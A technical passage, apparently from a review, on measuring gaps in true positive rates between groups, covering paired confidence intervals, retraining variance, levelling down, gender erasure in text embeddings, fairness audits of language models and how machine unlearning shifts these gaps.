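Two models that judge the same people usually agree about most of them. Among the 100 qualified people in group b, the decisions might be:

| | Changed model accepts | Changed model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original model accepts | 76 | 4 |
| Original model refuses | 10 | 10 |

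The 6-point gain depends entirely on the 14 people whose decision changed. Its standard error is

√(10 + 4 − (10 − 4)²/100) / 100 = 3.7 percentage points.

An auditor who treated the two results as independent samples would get a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.86 × 0.14/100), or 5.3 points. This is too high because the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and the two decisions about the same person tend to be positively correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever two language models answer the same questions, since it gives more precision without more data. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same advice.

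Fewer switches make the estimate more precise. If the changed model had accepted 6 more people and newly refused nobody, the gain would still be 6 points but the standard error would be 2.4. The table also shows that 4 qualified people lost their loans, which can't be seen from the two rates alone.

Medical researchers use the same kind of table to compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients, as *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* explains. The standard significance test, McNemar's, divides the squared difference between the counts of the two kinds of switch by their total. *Biostatistics* applies it to 156 patients who had back surgery. Before the operation 63 could walk more than 500 metres, and afterwards 80 could, because 37 gained the ability and 20 lost it. The test statistic is (37 − 20)²/57 = 5.07, which gives a p-value of 0.024.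 A test that treated the results as coming from two separate groups of patients would give a p-value of about 0.053, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05.

For group b, the statistic is (10 − 4)²/14 = 2.57, with a p-value of 0.11. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, notes that a variant called the mid-p test is often preferable in small samples. Here it gives a p-value of 0.12, so even the paired comparison can't rule out chance.

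McNemar's test covers only one group, but the change in the gap depends on both. Suppose 30 qualified people in group a gained a loan and 30 lost one. Group a's rate stays at 86%, and the standard error of its change is 0.8 points. The standard error of the change in the gap is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors, which is 3.8 points. The 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from about −1 to +13 points.

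A paired bootstrap gives a similar interval without a formula. The auditor draws people at random with replacement from each group, keeps both models' decisions for everyone drawn, recalculates the change in the gap and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* uses 50,000 of these resamples to compare models on 50 patients. Pairing doesn't make up for a very small sample. Only 12 of the patients had malignant tumours, so a model that finds 11 of them has a true positive rate of 92%, with an interval from 62% to nearly 100%.

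If some people appear in the test set more than once, perhaps because they applied for several loans, the auditor should draw people instead of applications. Otherwise the interval will usually be too narrow.

### Differences between training runs

All these calculations concern two particular models. If the lender retrained the original model with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), the gap would probably change. *Fairness Theatre* states that its intervals leave out the variation that retraining would cause, because its bootstrap keeps each method's learned parameters fixed.

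The measured gap can vary widely when the same model is retrained on the same data. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network 50 times on census income data, keeping the training and test sets fixed. Their main measure, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates between men and women, varied widely between runs, even with common debiasing methods. The model's overall performance varied much less.

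Most of the variation in the gap came from the order of the training examples. When Ganesh and colleagues kept the order fixed and changed only the network's starting parameters, the gap barely differed between runs. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable. The most recent examples also had the most influence, so the gap could change a lot from one pass through the data to the next. The researchers could widen or narrow the gap by choosing the order for a single pass, with little effect on overall performance.

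When a debiasing or unlearning method works by training an existing model a little longer, the gap may change simply because the model saw some examples last. A sensible control is to continue ordinary training for the same number of steps and measure the gap again.

Repeating the whole experiment with several seeds shows how much of a change is due to the method. Say five runs narrow the gap by 6, −1, 4, 9 and 2 points. The average is 4, with a standard error of 1.7 and a 95% interval from −0.7 to 8.7. A developer who reported only the fourth run could claim a 9-point improvement. More runs would narrow this interval, but they wouldn't reduce the error from having only 100 qualified people in group b, because every run would use the same 100.

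Training many large models may take too much compute. Ganesh's team suggests training one model, measuring the gap after each pass through the training data once accuracy has settled, and using the spread of those measurements to estimate the spread between runs. They tested this on small networks, so it might not work as well for very large models.

Tomar shows how a comparison with reruns can change the interpretation of a result. He simulated audits that recommend a debiasing method and found that hiding some or all of the protected-attribute labels changed the recommendation 37% of the time. That sounds as if missing labels make audits unreliable. But with every label present, rerunning the audit with another seed changed the recommendation 54% of the time. (The reruns also drew new samples of data, so the seed's effect on training explains only part of this.)

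### Separating deletion from approximation

To evaluate unlearning, an auditor needs a third model, the one retrained from scratch on the retain set. Suppose the signed gap is −4 points in the original model, −7 in the retrained model and −9 in the model that an approximate method has updated. The total change is

(−9) − (−4) = [(−7) − (−4)] + [(−9) − (−7)] = −3 − 2 = −5.

Deleting the data widened the gap by 3 points, and the unlearning algorithm's approximation widened it by another 2. Perfect unlearning would remove only those 2 points and leave the gap at −7, so a lender that wants to reduce it further has to collect more data or debias the model.

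A method that does nothing can look good if the updated model is compared only with the original. If the gap is −4 in the original model and −7 after retraining, a procedure that returns the original unchanged leaves the gap at −4 and appears to have done no harm, even though it has deleted nothing. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore recommends reporting results for the original, retrained and updated models side by side, with the unedited original as a control. The paper concerns models of materials, but the same reasoning applies to models of people.

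The calculation needs signed gaps. If deletion moves the gap from −3 to +3, the absolute value stays at 3 and deletion seems to have no effect.

It also needs more than one retrained model. A single retrained model is one draw from the distribution that exact unlearning has to match, as *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines it. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs, two retrained models will typically differ by nearly 3 points, so the 2-point approximation effect above could be chance. With ten retrained and ten updated models, each from its own training run, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.9 points, and a 2-point effect would be more than twice that.

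The updated model can have the same gap in true positive rates as a retrained model and still retain information from the deleted data. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes metrics that verify removal from metrics that measure how closely a method approximates retraining. The gap is the second kind of metric. Two models can have the same gap but make different decisions about many individuals, so an auditor should also count how many qualified people in each group get different decisions from the updated and retrained models.

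### Levelling down

A classifier with true positive rates of 80% and 60% can reach a gap of zero in several ways. If group a has 60 qualified people and group b has 30, three of them are:

| | Group a | Group b | Gap | Qualified people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | −20 points | 24 |
| Raise group b | 80% | 80% | 0 | 18 |
| Meet in the middle | 70% | 70% | 0 | 27 |
| Lower group a | 60% | 60% | 0 | 36 |

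All three changed models get the same score, but the one that lowers group a's true positive rate refuses twice as many qualified people as the one that raises group b's. The gap shrinks by group b's gain plus group a's loss, and only the separate rates show how much came from each.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object most strongly to losses in the better-treated group that do nothing for the other group. They imagine a system that misses more future lung cancers among black patients than white patients. A hospital can lower the threshold for black patients and find more of their cancers, though this also leads to more unnecessary scans. If it then closes the rest of the gap by relabeling some white patients as low risk, it misses more cancers without helping anyone. When the number of loans or scans is fixed, however, one group's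 loss may make the other's gain possible.

They argue that levelling down naturally results from maximising accuracy subject to equality. Reversing the decisions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such decisions. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore usually means accepting some borderline people in one group and refusing some in the other.

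To test this, they ran example code from the guides to two popular toolkits. With Fairlearn on the Adult income data, they enforced demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. With AIF360, they reweighted German credit data. In every case, the gap narrowed partly because the better-treated group did worse. They also cite image recognition work by Zietlow and colleagues, where most fairness methods improved equal opportunity while lowering the average true positive rate of every group.

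This evidence shows that levelling down is easy to produce but doesn't establish how often it happens. Mittelstadt and colleagues say its frequency is hard to determine because papers usually report only the gap. They argue that such losses are avoidable and propose requiring a minimum rate for every group as an alternative. They report that this can improve results for disadvantaged groups without making other groups worse off.

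Chen and colleagues applied eight debiasing methods to 32 tabular-data tasks with one protected attribute and ran each of the 256 combinations 20 times. The privileged group's true positive rate fell significantly in 51% of combinations and rose in 7%. The unprivileged group's rate rose in 55% and fell in 4%. They call this pattern "zero-sum" and distinguish it from levelling down, since the unprivileged group usually gained.

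Methods differed in how much they lowered the privileged group's true positive rate and how much they raised the other group's. Averaged over the tasks, reweighting the training data lowered the privileged group's rate from 70% to 65% and raised the other group's from 61% to 66%, so each group accounted for about half of the change in the gap. A correction for equalized odds lowered the privileged group's rate by 4.3 points and raised the other group's by only 2.5. The privileged group's losses may not be necessary. When Chen's team applied the best-performing method to the unprivileged group alone, that group's results improved, the privileged group's stayed the same and overall performance was comparable.

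Tomar found a more severe version when he applied equalized-odds thresholds to census data. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Part of the drop arose because the method was designed to maximise the average of the true positive and true negative rates, not accuracy. That average fell by 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. Very few of these models would have passed his own audit, which rejected any model more than 1 point less accurate than the original.

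Levelling down also occurs outside classification. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system Meta adopted under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain ads. With real ads, the system reduced the differences measured under the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

A model can also have a small gap before it is changed because it treats every group badly. In the study by Khazaie and colleagues, Llama-3.2-Vision guessed at a person's role or status in 99% of the cases where a photograph couldn't support an answer. Of the eight models tested, it had the smallest gap between demographic groups, because it made unsupported guesses about nearly everybody.

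### What a report should contain

Tomar proposes nine disclosures for fairness audits, including every method the auditor considered and the results of reruns with other seeds. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that developers should always report accuracy by group after unlearning, because the average can hide large losses. For a comparison of true positive rates before and after a change, a report should give:

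- the formula for the gap, with its sign, the favourable class and the group treated as disadvantaged
- the source of the test set and the number of qualified people in each group, including combinations of protected attributes
- the decision threshold for each model, or the rule for choosing it
- each group's true and false positive rates before and after the change
- the number of qualified people in each group who gained acceptance and the number who lost it
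- a paired confidence interval for the change in the gap
- the number of training runs, the spread of their results and every method tried
- for unlearning, how the developer chose the forget set, and the same figures for the retrained model

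## What the metric shows about debiasing in text and language models

Much of the evidence on debiasing for text comes from one task, predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. Each biography has a recorded occupation, so predictions can be checked. Missed predictions also have practical consequences, because a recruiter using a classifier to search for surgeons will miss the ones it fails to recognise.

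### One gap for each occupation

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. They inferred gender from pronouns, so the data cover only men and women.

Each of the 28 occupations has its own gap. Women are worse off in some occupations and men in others, so every gap below is the women's true positive rate minus the men's. The simplest classifier, which records only which words appear, recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points.

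The gaps tracked the make-up of each occupation. Across occupations, the correlation between the gap and the share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the classifier. This makes existing imbalances worse. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier recognised:

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116.

If each round's recognised candidates formed the next round's pool, women's share would keep falling, as De-Arteaga and colleagues showed in simulations.

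They then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies. The gaps narrowed and accuracy stayed about the same, but the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was still 0.71 to 0.74. Because of redundant encoding, a classifier could still guess gender correctly from the edited text 68% of the time in a sample balanced by gender and occupation, using words such as "women", "husband" and "mother".

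The metric also reveals a weakness in tests that swap "he" for "she" and check whether the prediction changes. Swapping changed 5% to 12% of the original predictions. It can't change the predictions of a classifier that never receives those words, yet such a classifier still had gaps in true positive rates.

### The root-mean-square gap

To compare debiasing methods, researchers usually combine the 28 gaps into one number. A simple average won't do, because gaps of −16.5, +12 and 0 points would average only −1.5. The root-mean-square (RMS) gap squares each gap, averages the squares and takes the square root:

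RMS gap = √( (gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gap₂₈²) / 28 ).

The RMS of the three gaps above is 11.8 points. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so one gap of 40 points and three of zero have the same RMS as four gaps of 20.

The RMS gap counts every occupation equally, even though the original test set has about 350 rappers and 29,600 professors. It also has no sign, so it can't show which gender has the lower true positive rate. Sampling error inflates it, as it does other unsigned measures.

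### Erasing gender from a representation

A modern text classifier converts a biography into a list of numbers, called an embedding or representation, then predicts the occupation from those numbers. If developers could remove gender from the embedding, the prediction step couldn't use it.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this by iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embedding. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers, so its weights form a direction, w. They then remove the part of every embedding x that lies along that direction:

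x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w.

For example, if w = (3, 4) and x = (5, 10), the weighted sum is 55 and w·w is 25. Subtracting 55/25 = 2.2 times w from x leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose weighted sum is zero. The weighted sum becomes zero for every embedding, so this classifier can no longer predict gender. A new classifier can usually still predict it using a different direction, so the procedure repeats until no new classifier does better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds for embeddings from BERT, an early language model from Google. They then refit the occupation classifier on what remains of the embeddings.

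*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with one formula. It relies on a proof that linear predictors of gender can do no better than a constant guess exactly when men's and women's embeddings have the same average. The method rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction in which the two averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. Among all linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the embeddings least. Applying it to a new biography doesn't require knowing the person's gender.

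Both methods reduced the gap on the biographies:

| Embedding and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RMS gap before | RMS gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, nullspace projection | 78.2% | 80.1% | 20.3 points | 12.4 points |
| Word vectors, nullspace projection | 78.1% | 73.0% | 18.4 points | 8.9 points |
| BERT, nullspace projection | 80.9% | 75.2% | 18.4 points | 9.5 points |
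| BERT, LEACE | 79.3% | 77.3% | 19.8 points | 8.4 points |
| BERT, LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 19.8 points | 15.8 points |

The most worrying result is in the last row, where refitting the occupation classifier on the erased embeddings gained 0.8 points of accuracy but undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. Anyone else who trains a new classifier on the erased embeddings would have the same problem.

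Erasure lowers accuracy more when the group strongly predicts the target. Ravfogel and colleagues also predicted whether tweets in African American English and Standard American English were happy or sad. When each dialect made up half of each class, erasure reduced the gap from 19 points to 16 and accuracy from 76% to 75%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and the other made up 80% of the sad ones, erasure reduced the gap from 45 points to 15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. The classifier had gained some of that lost accuracy by using dialect as a clue to mood.

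### Why a gap can survive erasure

Equal opportunity compares men and women within an occupation, while these guarantees compare them across all occupations. *LEACE* shows that its condition is equivalent to a form of demographic parity, in which every linear score has the same average in each group. This parity can conflict with equal true positive rates when the share of surgeons differs between men and women.

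Suppose 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are surgeons, and everyone else is a nurse. For both genders, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, around an average of 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses. A classifier that labels everyone above 0.5 a surgeon recognises 84% of male surgeons and 84% of female surgeons. But the average score is 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, so the score partly reveals gender, and erasing gender requires removing this difference. If erasure lowers men's scores by 0.3 and raises women's by 0.3, the classifier recognises 66% of male surgeons and 95% of female surgeons, a gap of 29 points that did not exist before.

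Real biography classifiers usually start with a gap in the other direction, so a shift like this helps at first, but it may be larger or smaller than the gap.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers embeddings that hide an attribute from linear predictors overall, when that attribute is associated with the task. It proves that if such an embedding still carries a linear signal about the task, it must also carry one about the attribute within at least one task class. In biographies, for example, gender would remain readable among surgeons, among nurses, or both.

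Their tests used images and measured how well scores rank cases, not true positive rates, but one result closely resembles the surgeon example. The models had to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. The table shows how often a patient with a collapsed lung scored higher than one with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

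| Embedding | Collapsed lung, with tube | Collapsed lung, no tube |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 89% |
| After LEACE | 61% | 81% |
| After erasing the tube within each diagnosis | 89% | 85% |

LEACE reversed the difference and made it larger. The last row is a variant by He and colleagues that equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. It is closer to the idea of equalized odds, and it preserved much more of the diagnostic signal. But it needs training data with enough cases in every combination of task and attribute, and only 170 of the 19,237 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

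Ravfogel and colleagues had partly anticipated this. In each round, they trained the gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation, which pushes the erasure to work within occupations. That may be why their gaps stayed low even though their procedure refits the occupation classifier. But they also removed far more directions than LEACE does, which could also explain the low gaps.

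Erasure can also fail because a later step isn't linear. After nullspace projection on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. Ravfogel and colleagues state that their method doesn't generally produce equal opportunity. A developer therefore has to measure the gap in true positive rates after erasure, using the classifier that will make the decisions. If the gap is still too large, constraints during training or corrections afterwards target it more directly.

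### Stance detection with language models

Large language models can classify text from written instructions, with no training on the task. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether posts were for or against a politician or a policy. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5, all old by then.

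The datasets didn't identify the writers, so the groups were based on the writing itself. Software labelled tweets about three American politicians as African American or Standard American English, and a readability formula sorted other posts into four levels of complexity. The table gives the average absolute gap.

| Groups | Mistral | Llama | Falcon | FLAN-T5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
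| Text complexity | 12 points | 7 points | 20 points | 12 points | 8 points |
| Dialect | 9 points | 8 points | 7 points | 8 points | 4 points |

The dialect figures are weak evidence of bias because only 339 tweets were in African American English. If these divide evenly among three politicians and two stances, each true positive rate is based on about 56 tweets. With a rate near 70%, sampling error alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 5 points. Dubreuil and colleagues say the dialect results show very little bias, though they report that FLAN-T5 more readily linked African American English with opposition to Donald Trump.

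Some complexity gaps were much larger. Mistral was up to 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simply written posts than in others. Llama's small gaps are hard to interpret, because it gave neither permitted answer for 61% of the tweets in the dialect data.

Being labelled "in favour" of a politician isn't a benefit, so the study computed the gap in true positive rates twice, once with "favour" as the positive class and once with "against". If a model always chooses one of these two labels, equal true positive rates for both classes amount to equalized odds. The study did not test any mitigation methods.

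### Predicting housing from case notes

The favourable outcome is also unclear in Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*. The data cover 471 clients of a nonprofit that works with homeless people. Llama models with 17 and 70 billion parameters predicted the best housing each client would reach by 2021. The four possible outcomes ranged from remaining on the streets to permanent supportive housing. The models received each client's record as text, sometimes with a summary of outreach workers' notes.

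The groups were men and women, and white, black and other clients. For each outcome, Lee and colleagues compared a group's true positive rate with the rate for everyone, then reported the average and the largest difference. This makes disparities look smaller than a direct comparison between groups would. The main results for the larger model, with a random forest for comparison, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Average difference | Largest difference |
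|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.2% | 7.1 points | 17.4 points |
| Llama 70B, instructions only | 23.2% | 1.2 points | 11.2 points |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 7.1 points | 20.9 points |
| Fine-tuned, with summaries | 68.6% | 2.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Fine-tuned, with summaries and a cue | 68.6% | 6.0 points | 47.0 points |

Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task. The cue drew the model's attention to the client's best housing before 2019, the feature the random forest relied on most. Lee and her co-authors suggest that this feature reflects unequal access to housing in the past.

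The model with the smallest average difference in true positive rates was right less than a quarter of the time. Without fine-tuning, the models tended to predict shelter or transitional housing, and a model that makes the same prediction for everyone has equal true positive rates in every group.

The summaries seem to be an easy way to reduce disparities, but the sample is too small to establish that. The test set was 15% of the clients, or about 71 people. The data had roughly four men for every woman, so the test set had about 14 women, or three or four for each outcome. One changed prediction could move the women's true positive rate for an outcome by 25 points or more.

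Lee and colleagues also tried more deliberate remedies, including leaving out the protected attributes and adding artificial records of women, but none consistently improved fairness or accuracy. Their measure counts all four outcomes equally, but how much each one matters to a client depends on how the nonprofit uses the prediction. If it offers extra help to people predicted to stay on the streets, the worst outcome, then people who would otherwise stay there benefit from a correct prediction.

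### Training on synthetic biographies

Changes other than debiasing can also move the gap. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied what happens when a language model is repeatedly trained on model-written text. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. They first trained the model on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among the 28 occupations. In each of five more rounds, the model wrote new biographies, which they used for training.

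The gap was measured by giving the model real biographies and asking it to choose between the correct occupation and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. The RMS gap between men and women was 10.3 points in the original model and 13.2 after the initial training on human text. The table shows the later results.

| Training text | Highest RMS gap | Final RMS gap | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
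| Human biographies only | 13.2 points | 12.6 points | 74.3% |
| Continuations of real openings | 20.4 points | 19.4 points | 77.4% |
| New biographies based on three examples | 18.8 points | 13.5 points | 71.7% |
| Continuations, restarting each round | 18.3 points | 17.9 points | 78.0% |
| New biographies, restarting each round | 19.7 points | 18.9 points | 81.8% |

In the top row, which serves as a control, repeated training on human text didn't widen the gap, so the increases in the other rows probably come from the synthetic text. In the third row, the gap widened but then returned almost to its starting level as accuracy fell. Each figure appears to come from a single sequence of training, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

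Proskurina and colleagues did not test a debiasing method, although they suggest that restarting from an earlier model in each round partly mitigates the problem. Restarting helped with continuations, but for new biographies the final gap was larger with restarts than without.

The RMS gap also does not show how unevenly the gaps changed across occupations. With continuations and no restarts, the gap for nurses grew from +9 points to +43, so the model became much worse at recognising male nurses than female ones. The gap for attorneys went from −21 to −49, and for surgeons from −4 to zero. By the end, attorneys, nurses and pastors accounted for 57% of the sum of squared gaps. The fixed alternatives may have contributed, since the only wrong answer offered for an attorney was "paralegal".

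### Text with no right answer

A true positive rate requires cases with a known right answer, a group for each case, and a label that counts as favourable. A request for a story about a nurse has no correct gender for the nurse, so there are no positive cases to count. The studies above avoided this problem by making a language model choose from a short list of answers. The resulting gap between groups describes that task and list, and the model could behave differently when it writes a reference letter.

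For open-ended text, researchers use stereotype tests instead. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. A model can still score 50% if it has strong preferences that cancel out, and the test doesn't measure whether the model correctly identifies a qualified person.

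Proskurina and colleagues ran CrowS-Pairs alongside the occupation task. The original model scored 55.63% on the gender pairs, and it scored the same after five rounds of training on continuations without restarts. Over those rounds, its RMS gap on the occupation task rose from 10.3 points to 19.4, which a developer relying on CrowS-Pairs alone would have missed.

Stereotype tests can also give conflicting results. Over the same rounds, the bias score on SoFA, which compares the probabilities of stereotypes about different groups, rose from 0.43 to 1.02. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, nullspace projection removed any significant association between male or female names and words for careers, family, science and art. But occupations that were close to male-associated or female-associated words in the original vectors mostly stayed close to them. The correlation between an occupation's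 original gender association and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

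## What deleting people's data does to the gap

Companies delete people's data on request to protect their privacy, but doing so can also change the gap in true positive rates, which debiasing is meant to narrow. The size of any change depends on who asks for deletion and on how the company removes their records from the model.

Some people are more likely than others to ask for their data to be deleted. Zhang and colleagues expect more requests from wealthy and highly educated people. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which attitudes to privacy varied with economic status, education and place of residence. Requests may also depend on what the record contains, since a borrower who once defaulted has a reason to want the record deleted.

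### How uneven requests move true positive rates

Suppose a lender uses the repayment rate of past borrowers with the same group and credit rating to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying, and accepts anyone above 60%. It has records of 100 borrowers in group b with a medium rating, of whom 70 repaid. Then 30 of the 100 demand that their records be deleted, and the lender retrains its model without them.

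| Who demands deletion | Repaid | Defaulted | Estimated chance of repaying | Decision on medium ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 30 | 70% | Accept |
| 30 people at random | 49 | 21 | 70% | Accept |
| 30 people who repaid | 40 | 30 | 57% | Refuse |
| 30 people who defaulted | 70 | 0 | 100% | Accept |

If 40% of group b's creditworthy applicants have medium ratings and the rest have high ones, the group's true positive rate falls from 100% to 60% when repayers delete their data. When defaulters delete theirs, the group looks safer than it is. The lender can then start approving a rating it used to refuse, which raises both the group's true positive rate and its false positive rate.

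Random deletion doesn't bias the estimate but makes it less precise, and small groups are the first to have too few records left for a reliable estimate. If only 10 of the 100 records remained, there would be about a one-in-three chance that 6 or fewer came from people who repaid, and the lender would then refuse everyone with a medium rating.

A lender that ignores group membership can have the same problem. Suppose 48 of 100 medium-rated borrowers repaid in group a and 80 of 100 in group b. The combined rate is 64%, so the lender accepts them all. If a random half of group b is deleted from the data, the rate falls to 88 in 150, or 59%, and the lender refuses medium ratings in both groups. Group b's true positive rate falls further than group a's if a larger share of its creditworthy members have medium ratings.

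### Three ways to remove a record

SISA (for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") is an exact method. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each shard is split into slices, which the developer adds to the training one at a time, saving the model before each addition. With 1,000 records, there might be five shards of 200, each with five slices of 40. To delete a record in the fourth slice of the second shard, the developer restores that shard's model as it was before the fourth slice, then resumes training by adding the rest of the fourth slice and then the fifth. The other four models don't need retraining because they never used the record.

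The retrained model that SISA matches is also a SISA ensemble. A single model retrained on the same data may have a different gap in true positive rates, because the ensemble combines the votes of five models that were each trained on only part of the data.

Amnesiac unlearning works on an ordinary neural network, which learns from small batches of records. During training the developer logs how much each batch changed the parameters. When someone requests deletion, the developer subtracts the logged changes for every batch that contained her record:

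new parameters = old parameters − sum of the changes from those batches.

This is fast but approximate. It also discards what the network learned from everyone else in the batch, and it leaves later changes in place, even though they built on a network that her record had influenced.

The Newton update uses calculus. At the end of training, the slope of the total loss is zero, because the parameters are the best available. Removing one person's loss from the total makes the slope nonzero again, and one step of Newton's method approximately corrects this:

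new parameters = old parameters + H⁻¹Δ.

Here Δ is the slope of the deleted person's loss, and H measures how quickly the slope of the remaining loss changes. For example, suppose a model with one parameter, θ, minimises the sum of (θ − x)²/2 over the values 2, 4 and 9. The best θ is their average, 5. To delete the 9, the developer computes Δ = 5 − 9 = −4 and H = 2, so θ becomes 5 − 4/2 = 3, the average of 2 and 4.

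The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic, but it leaves a small error for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Developers therefore add random noise to the training objective to make the updated model statistically hard to distinguish from a retrained one.

### Random deletion and deletion from one group

Zhang and colleagues compared SISA, Amnesiac unlearning and full retraining on three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and Bank, which records whether a Portuguese bank's clients took out a term deposit. They grouped people by sex and by race in Adult and COMPAS, and by age in Bank. All the models were small neural networks. The four fairness metrics were the equal opportunity difference, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, the difference in selection rates, and disparate impact (the ratio of selection rates).

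Before any deletion, SISA had no consistent effect on fairness with either 5 or 20 shards, though it lost some accuracy on the two larger datasets. After the researchers deleted 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the training data at random, no method was consistently fairer than the others. Amnesiac unlearning seemed the most likely to worsen the metrics and SISA the least likely. Results varied more on the Bank dataset, which the researchers attribute to its imbalance.

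Next they deleted half of one group's records, first from the advantaged group and then from the disadvantaged one. Retraining changed the fairness metrics only slightly, and Amnesiac unlearning gave similar results. This is only limited reassurance, because they chose the half without regard to outcome, so the deletions didn't distort the relation between features and outcomes within the group, as deleting the 30 repayers did in the lender's data. They also plotted absolute values, which would hide a gap that changed sign.

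The paper's main finding is that SISA was fairer than the alternatives under uneven deletion. The clearest evidence is for disparate impact, where one version of SISA had the best result in nine of ten comparisons. For equal opportunity, the paper gives only charts and a general remark that this version tends to improve all four metrics compared with ordinary SISA.

Disparate impact is a poor substitute for the gap in true positive rates because, as the earlier hiring example showed, careless selection in one group can equalize the selection rates while lowering that group's true positive rate.

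The successful version of SISA also puts the people most likely to request deletion into the same shards, so that fewer models need retraining. A company may not know who those people are, but the researchers assumed that the developer knew in advance which group would make the requests. The improvement may come from the sorting and have little to do with deletion, because a model trained only on members of one group can't learn to use membership to predict the outcome.

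### Why SISA might harm small classes

Koch and Soll reached a much less favourable conclusion in *No Matter How You Slice It* (2023), whose subtitle says that SISA "comes at the expense of minority classes". *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites their paper as evidence that SISA is incompatible with fairness.

Sharding makes rare cases rarer. If a class has 20 training examples and the developer spreads them at random over 20 shards, about 36% of the shards will get none. Voting can then make matters worse. Imagine that each of five models recognises a qualified person with probability 80% in the larger group and 40% in the smaller one, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority vote recognises 94% of qualified people in the larger group but only 32% in the smaller, so a gap of 40 points becomes one of 62. (Models trained on similar data tend to make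 the same mistakes, which weakens this effect.)

The two results can both be true because one concerns minority classes, meaning rare values of the target such as a high income in Adult, while the study by Zhang's team compared protected groups. If sharding makes a model miss more high earners among both men and women, its performance on the rare class falls, but the gap between the sexes may stay the same or even shrink. The favourable result also depended on placing people likely to request deletion together, while random sharding scatters them. A developer considering SISA should check each group's true positive rate before the first deletion request, since any damage from sharding is already present by then.

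### Deleting people from a model trained to be fair

A model trained with a fairness penalty is harder to update. The ordinary Newton update requires a total loss with a separate term for each person, so that the developer can remove one term. A fairness penalty compares people with one another. For equal opportunity, Oesterling and colleagues use

penalty = ( 1/(n_a n_b) × Σ (score of i − score of j) )²,

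where the sum covers every pair of a qualified person i in group a and a qualified person j in group b, and n_a and n_b are the sizes of the groups.

Suppose everyone is qualified, with scores of 3 and 1 in group a and 1 and 0 in group b. The four pairwise differences are 2, 3, 0 and 1. Their average is 1.5, so the penalty is 2.25. If the person who scored 3 has her data deleted, the remaining differences are 0 and 1, and the penalty falls to 0.25. Deleting her data removes two pairs and changes the divisor from 4 to 2. Squaring the average also multiplies her differences by everyone else's, so no single term represents her contribution.

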